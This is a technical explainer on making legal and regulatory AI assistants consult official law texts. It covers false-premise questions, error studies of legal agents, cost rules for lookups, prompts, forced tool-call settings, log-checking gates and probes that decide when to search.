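One of the GDPR questions is how the regulation requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement. A correct answer has to reject the assumption, but many of the systems answered as if it were true.

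The original benchmark has only 13 questions with a false premise, too few to support a conclusion. GPT-5 with BM25 made no unsupported claims on any of them. The expert's set has 26 such questions on the GDPR and, judging by the percentages, 31 on the civil code. On the GDPR questions with a false premise, GPT-5 with BM25 made at least one unsupported claim in 30.8% of its answers, about twice its rate on general research questions (15.6%). All six systems had a higher rate on these questions than on the other two types of GDPR question. The rate was 53.9% for Llama-3.1-8B with BM25 and 11.5% for GPT-4 with E5, which made no unsupported claims on the other two types.

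The pattern was weaker on the civil code. Four of the six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions, one of them by less than two points. The two GPT-4 systems did slightly better.

Magesh and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy highest on false-premise questions. Lexis+ AI, for example, corrected a question that assumed an outdated time limit for certain lawsuits, and cited the amended statute. The scoring partly explains the result. For these questions alone, a refusal counted as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources, and Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer nearly all of them. The 22 questions also differed in subject and style from the European ones. Together the two studies suggest that retrieval can help a model spot a false premise, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

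A search also can't directly refute the premise, because no passage in the GDPR states that there is no public registry. It can only return passages about assessments, safeguards and transparency, which make the premise look plausible, and the model has to detect that none of them contains the requirement. People who don't know the law are the most likely both to ask such questions and to miss a wrong answer.

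### Agents that search in several steps

In the tests described so far, the software searched and the model answered. An agent may search many times, choose between tools and revise its plan, which gives it more chances both to find the right law and to make mistakes. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and workflow on 3,414 test items on Chinese law, ranging from multi-step exam questions to case analysis and legal advice.

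The researchers sorted errors into two layers. The legal layer has 19 types of error in what the agent states about the law and the facts, such as a nonexistent statute, a wrong deadline or a missed exception. The process layer has eight types of error in how the agent worked, such as calling the wrong tool, misreading a tool's output or reaching a conclusion too early. A language model checked the whole record of each run, not just the final answer, against a list of points that legal experts had reviewed.

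Every combination had at least one error in most of its runs, ranging from 89.0% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 98.7% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

These are not everyday error rates, for two reasons. First, the researchers kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had each failed it on all four attempts. They selected the open-ended tasks differently and kept some of them in full. Second, a run counts as having an error if any of the 27 error types appears even once. If each type independently appeared in 8% of runs, about 89% of runs would contain at least one.

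The agents did worse than that illustration suggests, though. Zhou and colleagues also measured the share of applicable error types that occurred in each run. For the legal layer, this share averaged between 26% and 36%, so a run with 15 applicable types would typically contain about four or five of them. Errors also tended to occur together. Runs with a wrong deadline also gave the wrong route of appeal almost three times as often as expected by chance.

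All the systems had tools, so the results can't show how much the tools helped. Changing the workflow reduced GPT-5.4's process errors but didn't make its statements of law noticeably more accurate. It made process errors in 67% of runs when it planned all its steps in advance, in 60% when it alternated between reasoning and tool calls, and in 46% with a workflow designed for legal research. Its rate of legal errors stayed at about 90% in all three.

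#### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Zhou and colleagues separately examined the runs that correctly answered a question with a fixed answer. On average, 68% of these runs still contained a legal error, and 37% contained a process error. An evaluator who scored only the final answers would have marked all these runs as successes.

The share with a process error varied far more across the systems (7% to 85%) than the share with a legal error (61% to 78%). GPT-5.4 was at the low end for process errors in two of its three workflows, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest share.

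The 68% is probably higher than it would be on ordinary questions. When questions are very hard, lucky guesses make up a larger share of the right answers, and a lucky guess is likely to come with bad reasoning. The finding still matters for legal work because clients often need the reasoning as well as the answer. An agent might correctly tell the compliance officer that a system is not high-risk but rely on an exception that doesn't apply to it. If the firm then changed the system, it would be working from the wrong rule.

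### Retrieval, reading and reasoning failures

The errors that remain after a lookup fall into three groups, each of which would look different in the run's log. The AI Act examples are hypothetical, and the others come from the commercial tools.

| Failure | What the log shows | With the AI Act question | In a commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The text that settles the question is not among the results | The search returns only the 2024 version, with the old dates | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term |
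| Reading | The text is there, but the answer misstates it | The agent gives the new date for regulated products as the date for Annex III systems | Westlaw's tool reported a company's statement about its own policy as the court's ruling |
| Reasoning | The answer reports the texts correctly but draws the wrong conclusion | The agent gives both dates correctly but puts the firm's product under the wrong annex | Lexis+ AI cited the controlling decision alongside older lower-court rulings and concluded that the issue was still open |

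Accepting a false premise is usually a reasoning failure, in which the agent retrieves accurate passages but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to each product's hallucinations. Their categories don't match these three exactly. "Reasoning error" includes misreading a passage, and "inapplicable authority", such as a case from the wrong court, can arise at any stage. A hallucination can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

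| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated responses | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These figures are easier to compare as shares of all the questions, because Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the others. Poor retrieval contributed to errors on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, so the two were about equally good at finding documents. Misreading and faulty reasoning contributed to errors on about 5% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw, which means nearly all of Westlaw's extra errors arose after it had found its documents.

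These are informed guesses, because the products list the documents they retrieved but not the passages they passed to the model. A designer with access to the whole system can separate the causes more directly by giving the model the correct passage by hand and asking the question again. If the answer is then right, the search was at fault. The Japanese exam study by Choi and colleagues came close to this test. The models were given hand-picked statutes, and the graders still criticised how the models applied the law to the facts. Requiring a lookup would not have prevented errors of that kind, or most of the errors in Westlaw's tool, which had already searched.

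## Requiring a lookup through rules, settings and workflow

A designer can require a lookup instead of leaving the decision to the model. This prevents skipped lookups but causes needless ones if the requirement covers too many questions, so the designer first has to decide which questions it should cover.

### When a lookup is worth its cost

A lookup pays for itself when:

(error rate from memory − error rate with the tool) × cost of an error > cost of the call

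The left-hand side is the average benefit of making fewer errors. Zeng and colleagues used a similar comparison to explain how training rewards affect tool use. A designer can apply the comparison better than the model can, because the designer can measure both error rates for a whole category of questions.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | A filing deadline | A textbook definition | The date the AI Act entered into force |
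|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate from memory | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Error rate with the tool | 4% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Cost of an error | $5,000 | $2 | $1,000 |
| Average saving from fewer errors | $800 | $0.004 | −$25 |
| Cost of the call | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Better choice | Look it up | Answer from memory | Answer from memory |

For the filing deadline, the call costs five cents and saves an average of $800. If a compliance officer's time costs $60 an hour and the call takes ten seconds, the wait adds only 17 cents.

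For the definition, the saving is less than half a cent. That would change if a mistake cost more than $25, the break-even point found by dividing the cost of the call by the difference in error rates. A wrong definition in a signed contract could easily cost more than that.

In the last column, the lookup makes the answer worse. A model trained after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 has probably seen that date many times. But web pages about the Act also give its publication date and the dates when its parts start to apply, and a model that looks up the date might pick the wrong one. The more harm an error does, the stronger the case against this lookup. A better source could reverse the result by lowering the error rate with the tool. Zeng and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics, where a Python tool made models less accurate on easy problems.

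The error rate with the tool should come from tests of the complete agent, including runs in which it finds the wrong page or ignores the right one. The error rate from memory should include errors caused by changes in the law since the model was trained. If legislators change 6% of filing deadlines a year and the model's training text is ten months old, about 5% of the deadlines it memorised are out of date.

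Most deadlines won't have changed, so a rule that covers all of them will cause many needless lookups. The rule still has to cover them all, because the agent can't tell which ones have changed without checking.

For a regulatory assistant, the rule would probably require a lookup for dates, thresholds, fees, fines, the exact wording of a provision and whether it is in force. The model could explain general concepts from memory. The rule should depend on the kind of answer needed, not on words such as "current", which people often leave out. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that models searched less often when a question had no such cue.

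### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest way to require a lookup is to write the rule into the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. For a regulatory assistant with a tool called law_lookup, it might read:

```
Today's date is {today}.
Call law_lookup before you state any date, threshold, fee, fine or
wording from a law, even if you are sure of it and even if the user
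does not ask for current law.
If law_lookup fails or returns nothing, say so. Do not fill the gap.
Explain general concepts without calling it.
```

The instruction makes a lookup more likely, but nothing enforces it. Soni's finance prompt contains a similar rule, and even the best model in those tests had a skip rate of nearly 12%.

That prompt also tells the model to report an empty or failed lookup rather than make up a value. Without such a line, a model might answer from memory after a failed search, and the user would have no way of knowing.

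The prompt's sample answer may also have backfired. It begins with "Per" and the name of the tool, and copying that format may be why glm-4-9b and mistral-7b sometimes cited a tool they hadn't called. If a prompt asks for the source at the top of each answer, the model may name one it never consulted.

Developers' examples don't always favour lookups. In *Tool choice*, a tutorial in Anthropic's collection of sample code, Albert (2024) tells Claude to answer as many questions as it can from existing knowledge and to search only when it can't answer confidently. Albert explains that Claude can be too eager to call tools. In the published run, Claude Haiku 5.5 searched for the winners of the "most recent" Miami Grand Prix and Super Bowl, but answered from memory about the 2022 Super Bowl and the colour of the sky.

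All four decisions were sensible, but both questions that led to a search contained an obvious time cue. Without a cue, whether the model searched would depend on how confident it was, so the prompt suits a general assistant better than a regulatory one.

*Claude API*, a set of instructions for AI agents that write code for Anthropic's models, warns that what the agent remembers from training may be out of date. It tells the agent to check remembered patterns against the supplied files before writing, and includes a table of common outdated patterns and their replacements.

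A regulatory assistant's prompt could contain a similar list of recent amendments, including the AI Act's new high-risk dates. The list would help most where the model would otherwise give a confident but wrong answer from memory. But someone would have to keep it up to date, and it wouldn't help with amendments that nobody had added.

### Tool descriptions

A designer can also put the rule in the tool's description. Anthropic's API combines the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into one set of instructions, according to *定义工具*, the Chinese edition of the company's guide to defining tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar process.

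A description is therefore just another instruction, and neither guide gives evidence that models follow it more reliably than the rest of the prompt. Its advantage is that it stays with the tool, so every application that uses the tool gets the same rule.

Anthropic calls detailed tool descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance, though it gives no figures. It recommends at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each input means, and what the tool does not return. Its example of a poor description is one sentence stating that the tool gets a stock price. The good version adds which exchanges the tool covers, that it returns the latest price in dollars, and that the model should use it when someone asks for a current price.

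A description of the law tool might be:

```
Returns the official text of a provision of EU law as it stands on
a given date, with its publication reference. Use it for any question
whose answer is a date, amount, condition or wording from EU law,
including questions that do not mention current law. Do not use it for
national law. It does not return court decisions or commentary.
```

If the description said only "Use this when the user asks about current law", the compliance officer's question might not trigger it, because the officer didn't use the word "current".

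OpenAI suggests testing a function's description by asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information the model receives. Any questions the intern would ask show what is missing. OpenAI also warns that adding examples can make reasoning models perform worse.

The model also has to see the description. OpenAI recommends making fewer than 20 functions available at the start, and offers a tool search feature that loads others when the model searches for them. If the law tool has to be loaded this way, the model can also skip the lookup by not searching for the tool. A tool that the rule requires should be available from the start.

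Soni's finance prompt combined a general rule with notes on when to use or avoid each tool. Models still skipped calls, so a designer who needs to guarantee a lookup can't rely on prompt wording alone.

### Settings that force a tool call

Developers send requests to a model through an API, and the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google include a setting that controls tool calls. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* defines nearly the same options as the other two companies:

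| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | auto | auto | AUTO |
| The model must call some tool | any | required | ANY |
| The model must call a named tool | tool, with its name | function, with its name | ANY, with one allowed name |
| The model can't call a tool | none | none | NONE |

Google also has a mode called VALIDATED, but this still lets the model answer in ordinary text, so it doesn't force a lookup.

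Anthropic's API forces a call by writing the start of the model's reply, so the model can only continue it as a tool call. The model supplies the inputs but can't reason or explain anything first. In Albert's examples, when Claude Haiku 5.5 could choose whether to call a tool, it produced 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before replying to a remark about a meal. It produced none when the setting forced a call. Anthropic says, based on its tests, that this shouldn't reduce performance, but again gives no figures.

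The setting guarantees a call, but the call may be useless. The documentation for LangChain, a library for building agents, gives an example in *How to force tool calling behavior*. The developer forces the model to call an arithmetic tool and asks, "What day is today?" The model calls the addition tool with the numbers 2 and 3.

Requiring the model to call a tool, without specifying which one, is especially weak when one of the tools can deliver an answer. Albert's text-message assistant must always call a tool, either to look up a customer or to send the user a text, and it often meets the requirement by sending a text. A regulatory assistant with a law tool and a "send reply" tool could likewise send an answer from memory, so the setting should name the law tool.

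When a setting forces the model to call a named tool, the model still writes the inputs. In another of Albert's examples, Claude must call a tool that records how positive or negative a tweet is. Claude supplies the scores itself, so the log shows a successful call even though every number in it came from the model. The query in a forced lookup can also contain remembered facts. A search for "AI Act high-risk duties 2 August 2026" is likely to find pages with the old date.

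OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for inputs that the software already has. In a legal lookup, for example, the software can set the date on which the law must be in force, so the model can't request an old version.

Requiring a model to call a named tool doesn't always prevent it from making other calls. When a tweet mentioned four cats and two more, Claude made the required call and also used a calculator to add the numbers. Developers who want exactly one call from Claude also have to turn off parallel calls.

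The setting has to change once the call is complete, because the model can't write a final answer while it must call a tool:

```
call   = model(question, tools = [law_lookup], tool_choice = law_lookup)
result = run(call)
answer = model(question, call, result, tool_choice = none)
```

Anthropic's *Define tools*, an earlier English edition of the guide, notes that changing the setting invalidates stored message content. The API must then reprocess the messages, which makes the second request more expensive. OpenAI has an option that preserves more of the stored input by restricting the model to some of its tools without changing the full list.

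#### Models that reject forced calls

A designer can't rely on this setting with Anthropic's newest models. The English edition of the guide lists only Claude Mythos Preview as a model that returns an error when a request forces a call. The newer Chinese edition lists six such models: Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still accept forced calls but skip their reasoning when they make one.

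Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Fable 5 accepted all four settings, while Fable 5.1 accepts only "auto" and "none". *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide from LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many vendors' models, gives the likely reason: Fable 5.1 always reasons before it acts, and a forced call would skip that step.

LiteLLM converts OpenAI's "required" setting to Anthropic's "any", so an application that worked with Fable 5 can fail with an error after an upgrade even if its developer never used Anthropic's setting. The error is easy to notice, but if the application responds by retrying with "auto", it will appear to work normally and no longer guarantee a lookup.

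For these models, Anthropic recommends using "auto" with strict tool use, which ensures that the inputs have the right format if the model makes a call, but not that it makes one. Anthropic also suggests naming the tool in the user's message, but that is only another instruction. Any guarantee that these models look something up has to come from the software around them.

OpenAI's description of its own setting doesn't mention any models that reject it, but developers must use OpenAI's newer Responses API for tool calls with GPT-6 Astra.

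### Retrieving before the model writes

In a retrieve-first workflow, the software looks up the law and gives the text to the model before it answers. This is retrieval-augmented generation with a rule about when to use it. It works with models that don't support forced tool calls, because the lookup doesn't depend on the model making a call.

OpenAI recommends moving work from the model into code where possible, and combining functions that always run one after the other. A designer could apply this by combining the search with the download of the current legal text, so that the model always receives the full provision and can't answer from a search engine's short summary.

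The software needs some way to decide which questions require a lookup, such as a classifier that sorts them by topic. Suppose half the questions concern filing deadlines and half concern textbook definitions. Under the table's invented figures, looking up a definition wastes about five cents, while answering a deadline question from memory costs an average of about $800. A classifier that skipped lookups for definitions would therefore save money overall only if it sent fewer than about one in 17,000 deadline questions to memory.

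The result is different if a lookup would make the answers to the other half worse, as it does for the question about the AI Act's entry into force. Skipping each of those lookups saves about $25, so the classifier can misdirect up to 3% of the deadline questions and still save money. The main reason to use a classifier is therefore to avoid harmful lookups. When it is unsure and errors are expensive, it should choose the lookup.

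A fixed workflow can also search for the wrong thing. If the compliance officer follows up with "And for regulated products?", searching for those words alone won't find the right provision. A model can rewrite the question to include the missing context, but it might also add an outdated date from memory. If a tenant asks about a notice period without naming her state, the software should ask for it before searching.

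One search may not be enough. To tell a firm when its duties begin, the agent might have to find out which annex covers the firm's product before it looks up the date. The workflow can provide the first text and then let the model make more calls, but the model can skip those later calls.

The model can still answer from memory after the software has supplied the text. In tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-5 made more unsupported claims when the search found less of the answer.

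### Blocking an answer with no logged lookup

The strictest requirement is a gate, software that checks the log before releasing an answer. If the log contains no successful lookup for the question, the gate withholds the answer from the user.

One code sample in OpenAI's guide contains a minimal gate. A Go program asks the model for a horoscope and stops with an error if the model doesn't call the horoscope tool. The Python version has no such check. If the model didn't call the tool, this version would still send a second request telling it to use only a horoscope from the tool. The model would have no horoscope to use and could make one up.

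The gate has to check a reliable log, because an answer can include a false claim that a lookup happened. A reliable log is easiest to get when the developer's own software runs the tool. When the vendor runs the search, the developer may have to infer from the response whether a search took place. Pathirage and Srijomkwan looked for a search call in GPT-5 mini's output, citations in Grok's and more than one block of content in Claude's. Their check for Gemini was faulty, and a gate that relied on it would have approved every answer.

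A gate that checks only whether the agent made a tool call would also approve an answer based on a useless search. A stricter gate can check that the agent called the right tool, that the call was about the current question, and that it returned some text. It can also check whether the dates and amounts in the answer appear in that text.

The following pseudocode combines the workflow and the gate:

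```
function answer(question, conversation):
    kind = classify(question, conversation)
    if kind is "general concept":
        return model(question, conversation,
                     tools = [law_lookup], tool_choice = auto)

    place = find_jurisdiction(question, conversation)
    if place is unknown:
        return "Which country or state is this about?"

    query  = add_missing_context(question, conversation)
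    result = law_lookup(query, place, in_force_on = today)
    save_to_log(question, query, result)

    if result failed or result is empty:
        return "I could not find the official text, so please check
                this with someone who can."

    draft = model(question, conversation, result, tool_choice = none)
    if gate(question, draft):
        return draft
    return the official text, with a note that it needs a human reader

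function gate(question, draft):
    entry = find_in_log(question, tool = law_lookup)
    return entry exists
       and entry.result succeeded and is not empty
       and every date and amount in draft appears in entry.result
```

For the AI Act question, the classifier recognises a request for a date, and the mention of the EU identifies the jurisdiction. The software fetches the current text of Article 113, and the model writes its answer from that text. If the model invents a date, the gate blocks the answer and the compliance officer gets the article instead. The program uses only "auto" and "none", so it also works with models that reject forced tool calls.

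The date check is crude, though. Article 113 may well still contain 2 August 2026 as the starting date for other parts of the Act. If the model gave that date for the high-risk duties, the gate would find it in the text and wrongly approve the answer.

The gate can also block good answers, for example when the law states a period as "24 months" and the model writes "two years". In Soni's results, a program that looked for the returned value in each answer put the models' average rate of clean tool use at 71%. When two language models also voted on the labels, the average was 75%, partly because they recognised correct paraphrases. A gate with a similar matching rule would probably reject some correct answers, and loosening the rule would let more wrong ones through.

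When the gate blocks an answer because the model made no tool call, asking the model to try again may not help, since an agent tends to repeat its decision on the same question. Having the software make the lookup itself is safer. If the official source is down, the software should clearly tell the user so instead of letting the model answer from memory.

### How much a forced lookup might help

Few studies seem to compare optional and forced lookups on the same questions. In every task, Soni let the models choose whether to call a tool. Pathirage and Srijomkwan compared an optional search with no search. Cheng and colleagues overrode their models' decisions, but measured whether the calls matched the need for a tool, not whether the answers improved.

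Soni's figures do allow a rough estimate. Dividing a model's rate of clean tool use by the share of tasks with a valid call shows how often it used the tool properly once it had called it. If forcing produced a call on every task and the extra calls went equally well, this would become the model's new rate of clean use:

| Model | Clean use with optional calls | Estimated clean use with forced calls |
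|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 59.6% |

Forcing a lookup would help Qwen2.5-7B most, because its main problem was skipping tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B would still fail on two tasks in five, mostly because it did not use many of the results it received.

These estimates are probably too high. A model may skip the lookup on the same tasks where it would write a poor query or misread the result. In some of the skips, the model called a different tool, and requiring it to call some tool wouldn't fix those. Soni's tools also returned the expected answer whenever the model called the right one, but real searches don't always do that.

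A direct test would compare optional lookups, forced calls and a retrieve-first workflow using the same agent and the same questions. It would need some questions whose answers have changed since training and some whose answers haven't, because forced lookups are most likely to do harm on the unchanged ones. Soni's controls can't measure that harm, since any tool call on a control counts as a failure even if the answer is correct.

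## Letting the model decide when to look up

Looking everything up is expensive when an agent handles many questions. At the invented price of five cents a call used earlier, an assistant that answers a million questions a month would spend $50,000 on lookups. If it could answer 60% of the questions reliably from memory, skipping those lookups would save $30,000 and give users faster answers. Selective lookup, also called adaptive retrieval, aims for this saving by searching only when the model is likely to be wrong otherwise.

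Skipping a search can also improve an answer. *To Call or Not to Call* gives an example in which researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, what it knew about "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour and got a perfect score for factual accuracy. A search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about the clubs, and its score fell to 0.58.

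The main weakness of selective lookup is that it relies on the model to detect the limits of its knowledge, and a model that confidently gives an outdated date has failed to do so.

### Signals that a model may be wrong

A designer can estimate how reliable an answer from memory is in several ways.

As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it writes "2 August 2026" with probabilities of 0.97 for the day, 0.99 for the month and 0.96 for the year, the probability of the whole date is their product, 0.92. The software could search whenever this falls below 0.9. FLARE (Jiang et al., 2023) has the model draft its next sentence and searches if any token in the draft has a low probability. But a token can have a low probability only because "apply" and "begin" would both fit, even when the date has a high one, so the software should check only the tokens that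 state the fact. This also requires a vendor that returns the probabilities.

Checking whether repeated answers agree requires no special access to the model. The software asks the same question several times, with settings that let the answer vary, and searches if the answers differ too much.

Stated confidence is easier to obtain, because the software only has to prompt the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The rating can depend heavily on the prompt. *To Call or Not to Call* tested three ways of prompting models to report whether they needed help, and small changes in format noticeably changed the replies.

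A probe reads the model's hidden states, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. It adds almost no delay, but the designer must be able to run the model and have labelled questions to train the probe on.

Working out whether a model needs to search can take more computation than the search itself. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) therefore counted model calls as well as searches when it compared 35 methods on six sets of questions. Twenty-seven of the methods were standard uncertainty estimates that weren't designed specifically for search.

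### An agreement test with ten answers

Suppose the software samples ten answers and skips the lookup only if at least eight of them match. These results are hypothetical:

| | A fee set in an obscure order | AI Act high-risk date, model trained before the change | AI Act high-risk date, model trained on old and new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | €120 four times, €150 three times, €100 twice, €200 once | 2 August 2026 ten times | 2 August 2026 five times, 2 December 2027 five times |
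| Largest share | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Decision | Look it up | Answer from memory | Look it up |

The test works when the model is guessing the fee or has seen both dates, but it fails when the model has seen only the old date.

Sampling more answers doesn't help. If a model gives the old date 95% of the time, there is about a 99% chance that at least eight of ten answers will contain it. With 100 answers, the share would be close to 95%, so the old date would pass almost every time. If all ten answers had to match, the old date would still pass 60% of the time, and the model would search unnecessarily on many questions it answers well.

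Agreement among a model's answers shows how concentrated they are. A new law doesn't change that until someone retrains the model, so agreement can stay high even when the answer is out of date. Token probabilities and stated confidence have the same limitation.

The designer should base the threshold on measured accuracy, not on the percentage of answers that agree. To measure accuracy, the designer can run test questions, group them by how many answers agreed, and record how often the most common answer was right in each group. Stable topics should be grouped separately from recently amended ones, because when nine answers match, the model might be right 97% of the time on definitions but 50% of the time on deadlines.

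The cost rule for lookups determines how accurate memory must be for the agent to skip the tool. In the invented example of a filing deadline, a lookup costs five cents, an error costs $5,000, and the agent is right 96% of the time with the tool. Memory would also have to be right about 96% of the time to justify skipping the lookup. When errors are this expensive, few questions will meet that threshold, so an agent that looks things up selectively will look up nearly everything.

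### Prompts, reasoning and a probe compared

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests several ways of controlling when a model calls a tool, using the When2Tool benchmark. The benchmark has 18 simulated environments in three categories: calculations, facts, and procedures with many steps, such as tracing a program. One call is normally enough in 15 of them, and the other three require a chain of three calls. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The easy facts include the capital of France, and the hard ones concern invented places and events that no model could know.

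Without tools, the six open-weight models in the study solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. The difficulty labels don't fit every model, since the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 37% of the easy tasks.

The first approach was to change the system prompt. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly cut 0.46 calls per task, but it suppressed useful calls along with needless ones, and accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points on average and by 11.1 points on hard tasks.

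Another method was to tell the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Qwen3-14B then made 28% fewer calls, and its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 92.0%. But the two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then almost never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2%. The method's poor average results therefore mostly reflect a failure to produce valid calls, not bad judgement about when to make them.

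#### How the probe controls the decision

The method that the researchers propose, Probe&Prefill, works in four steps:

1. Run the training tasks without tools, and label each one according to whether the model got it wrong.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden states at the end of the question.
3. When a new question arrives, compare the probe's output with a threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer calls.
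4. Write the first sentence of the model's reply, stating either that it needs a tool or that it can solve the task directly. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite.

In 89% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the model, the probes scored a task that needed a tool higher than one that didn't. Reading the hidden states and running the probe took less than a millisecond.

On the tasks that normally need one call, the probe cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average, but the results varied widely between models. The table shows accuracy for five of the six models, with calls per task in brackets.

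| Model | Neutral prompt | "Use sparingly" prompt | Probe, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% (0.94) | 70.7% (0.22) | 88.5% (0.58) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% (0.98) | 77.3% (0.45) | 92.4% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% (1.07) | 93.3% (0.85) | 90.1% (0.51) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% (1.65) | 81.4% (1.27) | 69.7% (1.06) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% (1.95) | 84.2% (1.52) | 88.3% (1.28) |

For Qwen3-32B, a lower threshold of 0.3 gave 93.2% accuracy with 0.66 calls per task, so the probe could match the "sparingly" prompt with fewer calls. For Llama-3.1-8B, no threshold brought accuracy above 70%, and the plain prompt was clearly better. A designer would have to test the method on their chosen model before relying on it.

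The probe could also correct skipped calls. On the tasks with three linked steps, the Llama models called tools too rarely. With the best threshold, Llama-3.3-70B made 82% more calls and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

#### The probe against other signals

For Qwen3-4B, the researchers replaced the probe with three other signals and left the rest of the method unchanged. The signals were the model's stated confidence, its answer when asked whether it could solve the task without tools, and the probability that its reply would begin with a tool call.

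| Signal | Accuracy (calls per task), more calls | Accuracy (calls per task), fewer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% (0.76) | 84.8% (0.46) |
| Asking if it can manage without tools | 87.1% (0.76) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% (1.03) | 82.4% (0.52) |
| Probability of starting a call | 85.6% (0.76) | 78.4% (0.45) |

The model gave the same confidence score to many tasks, so using its stated confidence left few options between the two settings shown. The researchers didn't test agreement among repeated answers.

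The probe's advantage is less certain for ordinary factual questions. The researchers tested it with Qwen3-4B on six established sets of questions that may require a web search. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two documents, searches fell by half and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, searches fell by only 6% and accuracy dropped from 44.8% to 42.0%. Each of these two sets had 250 test questions, so a change of 2.8 points is just seven answers. The researchers also reported the best threshold for each set after seeing the test results, which overstates the method's performance.

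When2Tool also contains no facts that changed after training. A question about an invented place name is probably easier to flag than one about the AI Act's deadlines, because the name is unfamiliar to the model while the Act's old dates are very familiar. A probe might still learn to flag questions about legal deadlines if its training set included enough deadlines that had changed. But it would then be recognising a type of question, and a written rule can do that without access to the model.

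### Whether the search actually helps

A model may need help with a question that a search can't answer. *To Call or Not to Call* therefore separates need from utility. A model needs help if its answer without the tool falls below an acceptable standard. The utility of a call is the change in the score:

utility = score with the tool − score without the tool

If scores run from 0 to 1 and the model gets 0.9 without a call, a call can raise the score by at most 0.1 but could lower it by up to 0.9. The framework's last part, affordability, is whether the gain justifies the price. If the budget covers only 100 calls, they should ideally go to the 100 questions with the largest gains.

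The study is one of the few that compare optional and forced lookups on the same questions. Its seven models include GPT-5.5, which has since been succeeded. In one test, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, products and other subjects taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model scored the paragraphs for factual accuracy. Here are the results for five of them:

| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
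|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |

None of the seven models scored higher when deciding for itself than when always searching. Left to decide, Mistral Small never searched and scored 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing on average from searching, and when it decided for itself, it made some unnecessary searches and skipped some that would have helped.

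The last column suggests that a perfect decision about when to search would beat both policies, but it probably overstates the possible gain because it takes the better of two answers to each question. Even if searching made no difference and the scores varied at random, picking the better answer every time would raise the average.

#### An estimator of need

To improve these decisions, the researchers trained a small classifier on each open model's hidden states to predict when a lookup was needed. They couldn't do this for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI doesn't expose its hidden states.

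The classifier raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral Small's from 0.70 to 0.79, but it did so by making both models search on more than 70% of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same as when it always searched. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, the classifier cut searches from 95% of the questions to 68%, and the score fell by only 0.01.

The researchers also limited the number of searches. When Gemma3-27B could search on 40% of the questions, the classifier scored 0.71 and the model's own decisions scored 0.67. However, the model used its searches on the first questions for which it requested one, while the classifier ranked all the questions before searching, which an assistant that receives questions one at a time can't do.

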